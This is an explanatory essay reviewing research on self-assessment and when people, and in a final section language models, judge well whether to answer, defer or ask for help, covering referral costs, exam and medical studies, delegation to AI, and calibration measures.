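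Another common suggestion is to consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons why one's answer might be wrong. This should work best for people who have the relevant knowledge but haven't used it. Croskerry could have asked what else might cause chest pain in a fit man of forty, and he knew enough to answer. Someone who has never heard of compound interest can look for reasons why £200 might be wrong and find none.

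More thought can also do harm. Atir and colleagues (2024) found that less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate about whether they knew a term, while more knowledgeable people judged it more automatically. They suggest that deliberating may sometimes give the first group a false sense of familiarity. If so, telling novices to reflect before deciding whether to ask could give them time to persuade themselves that they don't need to.

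For omissions, the remedy with the clearest evidence is to show people what they missed, but that takes someone who already knows. Engineers use safety margins, which don't require anyone to feel doubt. According to Dunning, architects calculate how much concrete a building needs to remain stable and then use eight times as much, to allow for dangers nobody has thought of.

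## What people do when they can answer or defer

A confidence rating costs nothing. Asking for a check takes up someone's time, and going without one risks a mistake, so people who can do either need to decide how sure is sure enough. The standard rule is to refer a decision when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a review, people should defer whenever their chance of being wrong is above 1 in 20, or in other words, whenever they are less than 95% sure. That threshold falls to 50% if a mistake is only twice as bad as a review, and rises to 99% if it is 100 times as bad.

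This assumes that the reviewer never errs. With a fallible reviewer, what matters is how much the review lowers the chance of error:

(own chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If the reviewer would get 3% of such cases wrong, the 95% threshold drops to 92%. So people who distrust their colleagues' judgement will refer fewer cases, even if they judge their own work perfectly.

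How well the rule works depends on how accurate a person's confidence is. Suppose a man is right 80% of the time but feels 97% sure of every answer, and the penalty is 20 for a mistake and 1 for a referral. If he applies the rule correctly, he never refers anything. Over 100 decisions, his 20 mistakes add up to a penalty of 400, whereas sending everything to a reviewer who never errs would have added up to 100.

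### Answering or deferring

In experiments they began publishing in 2007, Eva and Regehr gave people general knowledge questions and told them to answer only when they felt confident and to defer the rest. Participants then gave their best guesses on the deferred questions, which showed whether they had been right to defer. As a global self-assessment, they also estimated how many questions they would get right or had got right.

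These estimates were only weakly related to people's scores. But people deferred more often on the questions they eventually got wrong, and when they chose not to defer on such questions, they took longer to decide to answer. *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring* (Eva and Regehr, 2011) reported the same contrast in a pair of studies. Performance was strongly related to whether people deferred, how long they took to decide, and how confident they were in the answers they gave.

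Eva and Regehr take this as evidence that self-monitoring is a different process from global self-assessment and a much more accurate one. The difference in process is easier to accept than the difference in accuracy, because the weak relation is between people and the strong one is between questions. Suppose Anna and Ben would each get 60 out of 100 questions right. Anna defers 20 questions, all of which she would have got wrong. Ben defers 60, including all 40 that he would have got wrong. If they each estimate their score by counting the questions they felt sure of, Anna will guess 80 and Ben 40. Both are good at spotting risky questions, but Anna's estimate is twice Ben's even though they would get the same score.

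Anna and Ben differ in how sure they need to be before they answer. The experiments are good evidence that people can pick out their riskier answers, but not that people refer the right number of them. Fraundorf and colleagues suggest also asking doctors about whole topics, such as hypertension, to find out how narrow a question has to be before people judge themselves accurately.

*Influences on medical students' self-regulated learning after test completion* (Agrawal, Norman and Eva, 2012) used the same procedure with 67 medical students and a multiple-choice test. The students were right on 71% of the questions they chose to attempt and 40% of those they deferred. They chose much better than chance, but 29% of the answers they had felt confident enough to give were wrong. They were told to attempt only questions they felt confident about, but not how confident to be, and some may have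 settled for low confidence because a wrong answer harmed nobody.

When the students then saw the correct answers, they spent about twice as long looking at questions they had got wrong (8.3 seconds) as at those they had got right (4.0 seconds). They paid particular attention where they had misjudged whether to attempt a question, for example by trying one and getting it wrong. People seem to take an interest in their confident errors once they find out about them.

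### Signs of doubt in a licensing exam

Regehr and other colleagues later analysed the records of 3,597 people who took the first part of the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying exam, a high-stakes test that medical students usually sit at the end of their degree. Candidates couldn't defer to anyone, so the researchers looked for other signs of doubt in how long candidates spent on each question, whether they flagged it to come back to, and whether they changed their answer.

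| Sign of doubt | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Candidate flagged the question | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Candidate changed the answer | 8.4% | 24.0% |

On all three measures, candidates were more cautious when they were wrong. Flagging is the closest measure to asking for a check, but its results are the least reassuring, because candidates left about 90% of their wrong first answers unflagged. They may have doubted more answers than they flagged, since returning to a question takes exam time and they had no one else to check their answers.

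Stronger candidates distinguished more sharply between their right and wrong answers on all three measures. They also flagged more questions for a second look, 12.4% compared with 7.3% for borderline candidates and 4.2% for the weakest. This differs from the puzzle experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, in which weak performers had little confidence in anything. Part of the difference in how selectively candidates flagged is unavoidable, because someone who flags 4% of questions can't show as wide a gap between right and wrong answers as someone who flags 12%, even if both choose equally well. This limit doesn't apply to response times. Weak candidates slowed down less on the questions they got wrong, although they spent slightly longer on the exam as a whole.

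Weak performers might also look less perceptive only because the questions are too hard for them. The exam allows a partial check because it adjusted 120 of its 196 questions to the candidate's level. The researchers analysed these questions separately from the rest and found the same pattern in both sets.

They also asked whether some people are consistently better at this than others. Candidates who flagged selectively in one medical subject tended to do so in others, and the same was true of changing answers. But the three signs of doubt (flagging, changing answers and slowing down) were only weakly correlated, at .04 to .21, so the candidates who slowed down most on their mistakes were mostly not the ones who flagged them. This makes it doubtful that an employer could screen applicants for one general ability to know when to ask.

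### When mistakes cost points

To test whether people opt out at the right level of confidence, researchers have to set a penalty for wrong answers. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, gave people multiple-choice verbal analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?" Participants picked an answer, rated their confidence in it, and then either submitted it or opted out. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and opting out scored 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right, submitting it earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average, so people should submit any answer they are more than 50% sure of.

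In the first experiment, 42 Israeli undergraduates withheld their answers to 13% of the questions. They got 74% of the submitted answers right, but only 30% of the withheld ones would have been right. Their control, in the sense used earlier, worked well. They acted on their confidence very consistently, with an average correlation of .90 between a person's confidence and the decision to submit.

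The averages imply that they still withheld only about 29% of their wrong answers. If they had opted out of the same number of questions at random, they would have withheld 13%. Even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, they could have withheld only about 42% without opting out more often.

Ackerman expected people to click a button marked "skip" more readily than one marked "I don't know", because the latter admits ignorance. In an online experiment, two groups of 50 people used the two buttons about equally often. Embarrassment may therefore matter little when people answer alone at a computer, though they may behave differently in front of a senior colleague.

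People should require more confidence before answering when the penalty for mistakes is heavier. Ackerman describes a 1996 experiment in which Koriat and Goldsmith gave people 1 point for each right answer and deducted either 1 point or 10 for each wrong one. The confidence people required should have risen from 50% to 91%, but the share of answers they withheld rose only from 39% to 45%. This could be a sensible response if they felt between 50% and 91% sure of very few answers. It could also mean that people habitually give up at a certain level of doubt and adjust that level too little when the stakes change.

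Ackerman's own results tentatively suggest that people have a habitual threshold for how confident they must be to give an answer. Across three experiments with 596 people, incentives affected how often people opted out, but the average confidence of the answers they gave up stayed much the same. That average is only a rough measure of the threshold, since it lies somewhere below it. If the threshold does change so little, someone who moves from work where mistakes do little harm to work where they do serious harm may keep referring at the old rate.

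How often people opted out depended on the type of question. In research Ackerman published in 2014, people opted out of about 25% of a set of word puzzles and got 55% of the rest right. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question suggests an obvious answer that is wrong, they opted out of only 7% and got about 35% right. They opted out less on this test because most of their mistakes were confident errors. Ackerman concludes that people, if anything, opt out too little. She also cites research by Law and colleagues in which people who opted out more tended to have higher cognitive ability and better academic results, which fits the flagging in the Canadian exam.

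### Betting on one's own rank

People in these experiments judged single answers. At work, they may also have to judge whether someone else would do better. Two experiments by economists come closer to testing that judgment by asking people to bet on their rank.

In *Results on the Sale of Bad Grade Insurance* (2003), the economist James Andreoni describes offering students insurance on a midterm exam. Students could buy it after taking the exam but before it was marked. Buyers gave up 1 point and got 2 back if they scored in the bottom half of the class, so the insurance was worth buying for anyone who thought that more likely than not. Of the 38 buyers, 30 scored in the bottom half, compared with about 19 expected if they had known nothing about how they had done.

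Andreoni's result looks much better than Paul Ferraro's, where most buyers of the cheaper policy had bet on finishing just above the middle but finished below it. However, Andreoni's students only had to judge which half they were in, while Ferraro's also had to judge how far down they might be. Both results fit the 1999 experiments, where low scorers had a rough idea that they were weaker but didn't know by how much.

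We also can't tell from the 38 buyers how many students should have bought insurance but didn't, because that depends on the size of the class. In a class of 60, the 30 who claimed would be the entire bottom half, so the weaker students would have judged themselves very well. In a class of 200, another 70 students would have finished in the bottom half without insurance.

Cheung and Johnstone (2017), in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, observed everyone's choices. They had 120 people in Sydney add up two-digit numbers for five minutes, and told them that they would do so again later for money. In between, participants decided how to invest what they were going to earn. A safe account returned exactly what they put in. The return on a risky account depended partly on chance and partly on whether they finished in the top half of a randomly chosen group of four:

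| Result in the second round | Possible returns on each dollar in the risky account |
|---|---|
| Top half | $3 or $1 |
| Bottom half | $1 or $0 |

Someone certain of finishing in the top half can't lose by choosing the risky account, while someone certain of finishing in the bottom half can't gain from it. Participants also made a set of investments that depended only on chance, which showed how much risk they were willing to take. Cheung and Johnstone compared the two sets to infer how likely each person thought they were to finish in the top half.

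Since half the people in each group finish in the top half, these beliefs should average 50%. Checking that average is a fairer test than counting how many people think they are above average, because most people can reasonably think so. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, while a fifth of the bad drivers do crash. The 90% who have never crashed can each reasonably put their probability of being good at 5/9, and the other 10% know they are bad. Nine in ten drivers then think they are probably in the better half, but the average belief is still 0.9 × 5/9 = 50%.

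Before investing, a third of the participants learned only their score in the trial round. Another third also learned their rank among the roughly 20 people in the room, and the rest learned both of these and their rank in their group of four. Only the people who learned just their score were overconfident on average. In one version of the estimates, 16 of these 40 people invested as if they were at least 81% sure of finishing in the top half, and 9 of those 16 did.

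Some people still misjudged their chances after learning their rank. Among those with the most feedback, 12 acted as if they were at least 96% sure of being in the top half, and 9 of them were. Another 11 acted as if their chance was 4% or less, and 3 of them were in the top half. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out in the average. A manager who gave staff good information about how they compare with others might therefore correct the department's overall referral rate while some people still asked too little and others too much.

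The evidence for the effect of feedback is not very strong. The average amount people put in the risky account did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the overconfidence in the first group was not significant in the simplest of Cheung and Johnstone's preferred models. Their results also depend on assumptions about why people invest, since some people may bet on themselves because they enjoy competing or prefer to rely on their own efforts.

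When Cheung and Johnstone asked participants for their chances of finishing in the top half, few gave answers near 0 or 100%, but many invested as if they were nearly certain they would or wouldn't. This doesn't fit De Meza's remark that people talk confidently but act cautiously. The participants earned no reward for stating their beliefs accurately, so they may not have thought hard about the question. Still, a colleague who says she is 80% sure may act as if she has no doubts.

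### Asking because one feels unsure

People are usually less confident when they are more likely to be wrong, so it is hard to tell whether they seek help because they feel unsure or because the task is difficult. Desender and colleagues separated the two in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018). People were equally accurate on two versions of a perceptual task, one with weak evidence and one with stronger but more variable evidence, but they felt less confident on the second. When 20 participants could ask for more information before answering, they did so more often on that version. A preregistered replication with 50 people found the same.

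Confidence therefore affects whether people answer or defer, separately from any effect of difficulty. Self-escalation should work this way if confidence is accurate. But anything that makes people more confident without making them more accurate, like the easy geography quiz that led people to overclaim, will probably also make them ask for help less often.

People who underrate themselves can make the reverse mistake and ask for help they don't need. The clearest evidence comes from research on reminders. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people have to carry out several instructions after a short delay. They can rely on memory and earn 10 points for each instruction they remember, or use reminders and earn fewer. Someone who remembers 55% of the instructions unaided and 100% with reminders earns an average of 5.5 points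 per instruction from memory. They should refuse reminders when they would earn 5 points per instruction with them, and accept them when they would earn 6. This is the referral rule again, with the lost points as the drawback of getting help.

People in these experiments consistently use more reminders than they should. Their opinion of their own memory predicts how many they use, even after researchers account for how good their memory actually is. In one experiment, people's opinions were unrelated to their accuracy but still predicted how many reminders they used.

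Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured the excess in 164 people and tried to reduce it. Half the participants practised the task five times without comment. The others predicted their accuracy before each practice round and afterwards learned how well they had done and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves.

| | Practice only | Predictions and feedback |
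|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy from memory | 47% | 59% |
| Actual accuracy from memory | 65% | 70% |
| Points at which reminders became worthwhile | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Points at which people switched to reminders | 5.1 | 6.3 |

The people who had only practised switched to reminders too early because they underestimated their memories. If their memories had been as poor as they believed, they should have switched at about 4.9 points, which is close to where they did on average. The man who is always 97% sure overestimates himself, but he too loses points by acting sensibly on a wrong opinion of himself.

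Feedback halved the excess, from 1.6 points to 0.8. A second experiment with 416 people confirmed that the training worked and found that making predictions without feedback didn't help. The result is encouraging because five rounds of training take little time, but the participants could measure their accuracy exactly, which few people can do at work.

Better self-knowledge doesn't always change behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, similar training made people's confidence more accurate, but participants still used too many reminders. Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people may want to get a task off their minds, prefer steady results to a higher average, or want to avoid "looking stupid". That experiment didn't pay people for choosing well, but the later one gave a bonus to the top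 half of scorers, which may be why only the later training affected people's choices. Confidence also doesn't fully explain the opposite error of using too few reminders. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* found that more compulsive people set fewer reminders, and that overconfidence accounted for only some of the difference.

Reminders are also an unusually easy kind of help to accept. Most people know they have often forgotten things, and using a reminder doesn't involve another person who might judge them. People who rely too much on reminders may still be slow to ask a colleague for help.

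### How much self-referral catches

An invented example shows what a fairly good system of self-referral achieves. Someone makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. She refers 150 to a reviewer who never errs, and 60 of those are wrong. A reviewer who instead picked 150 of her decisions at random would catch about 15 mistakes. With costs of 20 for a mistake and 1 for a review, the options compare as follows:

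| Policy | Reviews | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Random review | 150 | 15 | 85 | 1,850 |
| Self-referral | 150 | 60 | 40 | 950 |
| Review of everything | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

Her judgement makes each review four times as productive as a random one and cuts the total cost by more than half.

But 40 of the 850 decisions she kept are still mistakes, and at these costs self-referral is only slightly cheaper than having someone check everything. If a mistake cost 30 instead of 20, self-referral would cost 1,350 and checking everything would still cost 1,000. The two policies cost the same when a mistake costs a little over 21 times as much as a review. So whether her self-referral is good enough depends on how much a mistake costs as well as on how well she chooses.

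It also depends on how many of the decisions she kept were wrong, which her reviewer doesn't know. The reviewer sees only that she referred 150 of 1,000 decisions (15%) and that 60 of those (40%) were wrong. That looks like sound judgement, but other people with the same referral figures could have made 4 mistakes among the 850 decisions they kept, or 200. To tell these people apart, someone has to check a sample of the decisions they kept, as with the expert who rarely asks for help.

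A random tenth of her 850 decisions would be 85, with four mistakes on average. Finding four would suggest a total of about 40, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to a hundred. Even if the sample contained none, there might still be nearly 30 among the 850. A small sample can therefore reveal that someone's confidence is badly misplaced, but it takes a large one to show that a person can safely decide alone.

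## Whether professionals and students ask for help when they need it

In most of the experiments on answering or deferring, people risked only a few points and nobody was watching. At work, someone who wants their work checked has to interrupt a colleague and may look less able for asking. When someone doesn't ask for help they need, observers can't tell whether they noticed the need.

The referral rule shows why. When a mistake is 20 times as bad as a review, people should ask whenever they are less than 95% sure. If a trainee minds the embarrassment of asking as much as four reviews, she will ask only when

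chance of error × 20 > 1 + 4

or in other words, when she is less than 75% sure. Her record will look like an overconfident person's even if her confidence is perfectly accurate. To find out which she is, someone would have to ask her privately how sure she was before she decided.

### How well doctors know their own competence

Doctors often choose for themselves what further training they need, which assumes that they know where they are weak. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, looked for studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam or an observed procedure. Out of 725 articles, 17 met their criteria, and these contained 20 comparisons. Thirteen found little relation, no relation or an inverse one, and seven found a positive one. Some examples:

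| What people judged | Number of people | Relation to the outside measure |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at injecting a knee joint (tested on a model) | 93 | Inverse (r = −.25) |
| Ability to appraise a research article | 62 | Not significant (r = .15) |
| Knowledge of three areas of general practice | 67 | Not significant (r = .19 to .21) |
| Skill at the psychological side of family practice | 41 | Positive (r = .29 to .50) |
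| Ability to recognise smallpox | 178 | Positive (odds ratio of 2.2) |

Counting studies in this way may make doctors look worse than they are. In a study of 67 people, a correlation has to reach about .24 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of .22, the average that Zell and Krizan found for medical skills, more than half the time. Several of the 13 disappointing results may therefore reflect the same weak relation that larger studies detect. The knee-injection result is harder to explain this way, because the more confident people did worse. A training course brought their confidence closer to their performance, but they remained overconfident.

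Most of these comparisons measure global self-assessment, so they are weak evidence of whether a doctor would ask for help with a particular patient. A small study in the review comes closer to testing this. Seventeen British general practitioners with extra training in children's palliative care rated their confidence and learning needs in 19 areas and kept diaries of their unmet needs. In the ratings, they recognised their needs in biomedical areas but missed 8 of the 11 most important needs, which concerned matters such as ethics, communication and teamwork. Because they kept the diaries themselves, they had apparently noticed some of these problems as they arose, then overlooked them when asked about their needs in general. This fits Eva and Regehr's view that people monitor themselves better case by case, though the sample is very small.

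Fraundorf and colleagues think self-assessment can still help decide what doctors study. Doctors could say which topics matter in their practice and how sure they feel about each, and a certification test could focus on the important topics they feel unsure about. But people also choose topics because they find them interesting. In one study of continuing medical education, quality of care improved only on topics that doctors had not wanted to learn about.

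People are also poor judges of what they have forgotten. When researchers asked people how much they would remember after a year, the answers were about the same as those from people asked about a week. A doctor who could once treat a rare condition safely on her own may therefore keep treating it alone long after she should have started asking for help.

### Difficult cases that felt almost as easy

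Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written case histories, two easier and two harder, and to record how confident they were in each diagnosis (Medical Xpress, *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy*, 2013).

| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55% | 6% |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

On the harder cases, the doctors' accuracy fell by almost nine-tenths but their confidence fell by only about one-ninth. Because confidence did fall a little, the headline's "unrelated" is slightly too strong. More confident doctors requested fewer extra tests, so their confidence seems to have affected what they did.

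The doctors asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, but according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, they mostly did not ask for more tests or consultations. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, told CRICO that their certainty on the harder cases was "really high", which overstates a rating of 6.4 out of 10. If a doctor's 6.4 means she has a 64% chance of being right, she has ample reason to consult someone, and not doing so is a failure of control as well as of monitoring. If it means only that she feels fairly comfortable, the rating doesn't show whether she noticed the problem. She also had less reason to ask than she would at work, because no patient would be harmed if she was wrong.

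On a case that only 6% of doctors get right, asking for help is useful only if the other person knows something she doesn't. Another doctor with similar training will probably get it wrong too, and may make her more confident by agreeing with her.

### Noticing and staying silent

Fraundorf and colleagues distinguish several things people can do when they are unsure: decline to answer, give a vaguer answer, look something up or ask someone. For example, a doctor who isn't sure that an infection will clear up in five weeks can say "two to eight weeks" instead. People are fairly good at choosing how vague to be and at deciding whether to answer at all. But they sometimes don't seek available outside help, even when they have little confidence in their answer.

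Fraundorf and colleagues attribute reluctance to ask for help partly to the time it takes and the social risk. The evidence on time is mixed, since one experiment found that the length of time a request took made no difference. The social risk may be greater for people from disadvantaged groups, who could confirm a stereotype that they are less able. If so, two trainees who judge their own ability equally well could refer different numbers of cases. Much of this research comes from outside medicine.

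In a 2009 BMJ study of medical trainees, Tara Kennedy and colleagues observed teams in three Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours and then carried out 36 in-depth interviews. When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees considered how important the clinical question was, but they also believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. They therefore saved questions for a good moment, worked out a plan before asking, or took the question to a particular member of the team.

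Working out a plan before asking for help is useful because it gives the supervisor something to correct, and the trainee may find that she already knows the answer. Saving up questions is riskier, because a patient's condition can worsen before the trainee asks. The study was designed to find out what influences trainees' decisions about asking for help, so it can't show how often they kept quiet altogether or how many patients this harmed.

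These trainees already know that they are unsure, so more accurate self-knowledge would do little for them. They would benefit more if asking for help revealed nothing about their ability. Suppose a hospital requires every trainee to call a senior doctor before sending home anyone with chest pain. A trainee then has no reason to avoid calling, because everyone has to do it. Such a rule would also have covered Croskerry's forest ranger.

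### Students with help one click away

Tutoring software removes most of the embarrassment of asking for help, because nobody is there to judge the student. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger studied how students used a geometry program that offered a series of hints on each step, the last of which more or less gave the answer. Some students still kept trying answers when they plainly needed a hint, and fear of looking stupid can't fully explain why. Others clicked quickly through the hints to reach the last one.

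The second group misused help that was meant for learning, but the same behaviour would be fine in a job where only the answer matters. A nurse who goes straight to the pharmacist for the correct dose has protected the patient, even if she learns little. Getting the right answer and learning conflict over time, though, because someone who always takes the answer may never learn to recognise a wrong one.

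Ido Roll, Aleven and other colleagues later added a feature that told students immediately when they had asked for help badly, for example by rushing through hints. In their second study, of 67 students, published in 2011, those who had the feature used help better. The improvement lasted into the following month, when the students were learning new material and the feature had been switched off, but they didn't learn more geometry. Asking well is therefore partly a habit that people can learn separately from the subject, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on beginners to ask for help.

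AI tutors make it even easier to get the answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Compared with the control group, students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice performance by 127% and largely avoided the lower test scores. A student in the first group who judged her ability by her practice results would have been badly misled and had little reason to ask a teacher for help before the test.

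### Handing work to a machine

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested whether people know which tasks to hand over to a machine. They chose 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, and gave ten possible labels for each. The AI, an image classifier from Google, labeled 77 of the photographs correctly. It also gave each answer a score, used as an estimate of the chance that the answer was right.

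In the first experiment, 449 online workers labelled the photographs for 5 cents per right answer. Some worked alone, while others could pass any photograph to the AI and earned the same 5 cents if the AI got it right. They knew how accurate the AI was but didn't see its answers.

The researchers also calculated afterwards what would have happened if the AI had done the delegating. They paired the AI with each member of a third group, who had labelled every photograph themselves. If the AI's score for a photograph was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, they used the person's answer. Otherwise they used the AI's.

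| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the work | 89.9% |

With perfect delegation, people could have gained 18 percentage points over working alone, but they gained about 2, which could have been chance. The AI gained 10 of the 13 points it could have gained by delegating. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the result below what it achieved alone.

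Fügener and colleagues explain this by a lack of "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what one knows. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They delegated the photographs they felt less sure about, but their certainty was a poor guide to difficulty. Average certainty and delegation followed difficulty closely on photographs that at least 70% of people could label, but not at all on harder ones.

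This is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems, because it compares averages for whole photographs. Suppose 30% of people can label one photograph and 60% can label another. Average certainty may be the same for both, and yet the people who are right about each photograph may feel much surer than the people who are wrong. The second experiment suggests that something like this happened. These are the results for the photographs that people kept, in the group that received no advice on when to delegate:

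| Certainty | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (highest) | 87% |

The table shows that the participants had some metaknowledge. However, they kept photographs they doubted instead of delegating them to the AI. This was a mistake because the AI's overall accuracy of 77% was higher than theirs at every certainty level below 4. On average they delegated only 13% of the photographs.

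Fügener and colleagues tested whether it helped to advise people to delegate any photograph for which they rated their certainty below 4. People given this advice delegated 34% of the photographs, but their accuracy was only 76.7%, compared with 74.8% for the group without advice. When the researchers applied the rule automatically, accuracy was 77.5%, no better than the AI alone. One reason may be that the AI found the same photographs difficult. If people were still right about 87% of those they kept, the AI must have been right about only 59% of the rest. Fügener and colleagues suggest that people may also have claimed a certainty of 4 in order to keep a photograph. Either way, a good rule for asking for help improves accuracy less when the helper has trouble with the same cases.

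The explanation also doesn't fit a later experiment very well. In that experiment, 289 people delegated under the same conditions, and half saw the right answer, their own answer and the AI's after every photograph. This feedback made no detectable difference. Both groups were right only about 54% of the time, compared with 77% for the AI, so they would have earned more by delegating everything. Yet half of the participants delegated no more than one photograph in 100. Fügener and colleagues argue that people were willing to use the AI, and participants in the second experiment did follow advice to use it. But something else must explain why people who see the AI outperform them still hardly use it. It could be stubbornness, pride or inattention. The researchers note that online workers' accuracy fell in general during the pandemic.

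People may also fail to ask for help because they overrate themselves. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence relied too little on an AI's advice. This would have put them at a disadvantage even if they had no embarrassment to avoid.

The comparison also gives the AI some advantages. Its scores were much finer than a four-point scale, and the researchers chose its threshold using people's average accuracy on the same photographs. Still, the result did not depend on an exact threshold, and it held when the researchers blurred the photographs, which reduced the AI's own accuracy to 54%. With the best threshold, delegating to people raised accuracy by about nine points.

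### Working with an AI on every question

Many people now use an AI throughout a task instead of handing parts of it over, which makes it harder to tell whose competence they are judging. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered the 20 law school questions that Jansen and colleagues had used, and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5.

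A second study offered a bonus for accurate self-estimates and included a group without AI:

| | Without AI (207 people) | With ChatGPT (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

In these results, people overestimated themselves about as much without AI as with it. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and self-estimates were 3.5 points higher, so participants accounted for its help almost exactly. The results still received a good deal of attention as a sign that AI makes people overconfident. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, reports that everyone overestimated themselves when using ChatGPT.

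The Dunning–Kruger effect still appears in the raw numbers when people use AI, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the same article that it "vanishes". In the first study, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 right and guessed they had got 15.3, while the highest-scoring group got 16 and guessed 17.7. The second study found the same difference between low and high scorers, with and without AI.

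Welsch's claim rests on a statistical model that allows for luck in the scores. One of its parameters is 1 when self-estimates rise in step with skill, and higher when they rise too slowly. It was 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI, and 1.01 for those with ChatGPT. According to the model, then, the ChatGPT users' estimates were too high at every level of skill, but not especially so at the bottom. That reading is reasonable, but there was little variation in skill to detect. More than half the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, probably because so many of them gave ChatGPT's answers. When describing how they had worked, 59% said they relied on it heavily.

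The participants' opinion of ChatGPT may explain much of their optimism. Afterwards, they thought it would have got nearly 18 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers tested it. Someone who copies an answer from a source she overrates will overrate the answer, even if she knows her own limits well. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = .21).

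This matters for self-escalation because an AI's answer can feel like a second opinion. In the first study, participants rated their confidence after each question from 0 to 100, averaging 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After consulting an AI, then, participants could not rely much on their confidence to judge when to ask someone else.

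Koch argues that AI improves people's work faster than it improves their understanding, and that people judge themselves by their work. The second study fits the claim about how people judge themselves, since self-estimates rose with scores. It doesn't support Koch's further claim that using AI makes self-assessment less accurate, because both groups overestimated themselves by the same amount.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger experiment with 704 people, found errors in the other direction. Participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. They underestimated themselves by an average of 0.9 points in a group without AI and 0.5 in a group with ordinary AI help. The differences among the five groups were not significant, so AI help had no clear effect on how well people predicted their scores. Confidence in single answers separated right from wrong better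 than in the ChatGPT study, at 75% without AI and 70% with it, and the difference between those two figures was not significant either. However, six questions give only a rough measure of self-monitoring, and the researchers had to leave out about 300 people who got every question right or every question wrong.

Another group received feedback on their metacognition, which reduced how much they relied on the AI but didn't make their predictions detectably more accurate. The geometry students also changed how they used help without any sign that they knew more about themselves.

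## How AI models compare with people in judging when to ask

Fügener and colleagues' image classifier chose well which photographs to hand to people, but it gave every answer a numerical score, and the researchers set the cut-off for handing one over. Most AI agents now run on language models, which produce text, so researchers have to decide what counts as a model's confidence. They can use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or prompt it to state a figure such as "80% sure". These measure different things, and according to a survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), even the design of the rating scale affects how good a model's stated confidence looks. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats stated confidence as the true test of a model's metacognition, because anyone using the probabilities is inferring the model's uncertainty from outside.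 Stated confidence is also closer to self-escalation, in which the agent has to ask for help in its own output.

Most of these studies measure resolution with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The people who answered law school questions with ChatGPT scored about 0.62. Meta-d′ is harder to use with language models because it requires questions with two options. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) explains that applying the meta-d′ formula to open-ended answers gives a metacognitive efficiency near 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper had this problem.

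### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and five language models yes-or-no questions generated by a program, so that the questions were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. People got 66% right and estimated that they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and OpenAI's o1 was slightly more accurate. But the models overestimated their accuracy by 20 (o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5) percentage points. Average confidence was similar for the more accurate and less accurate models.

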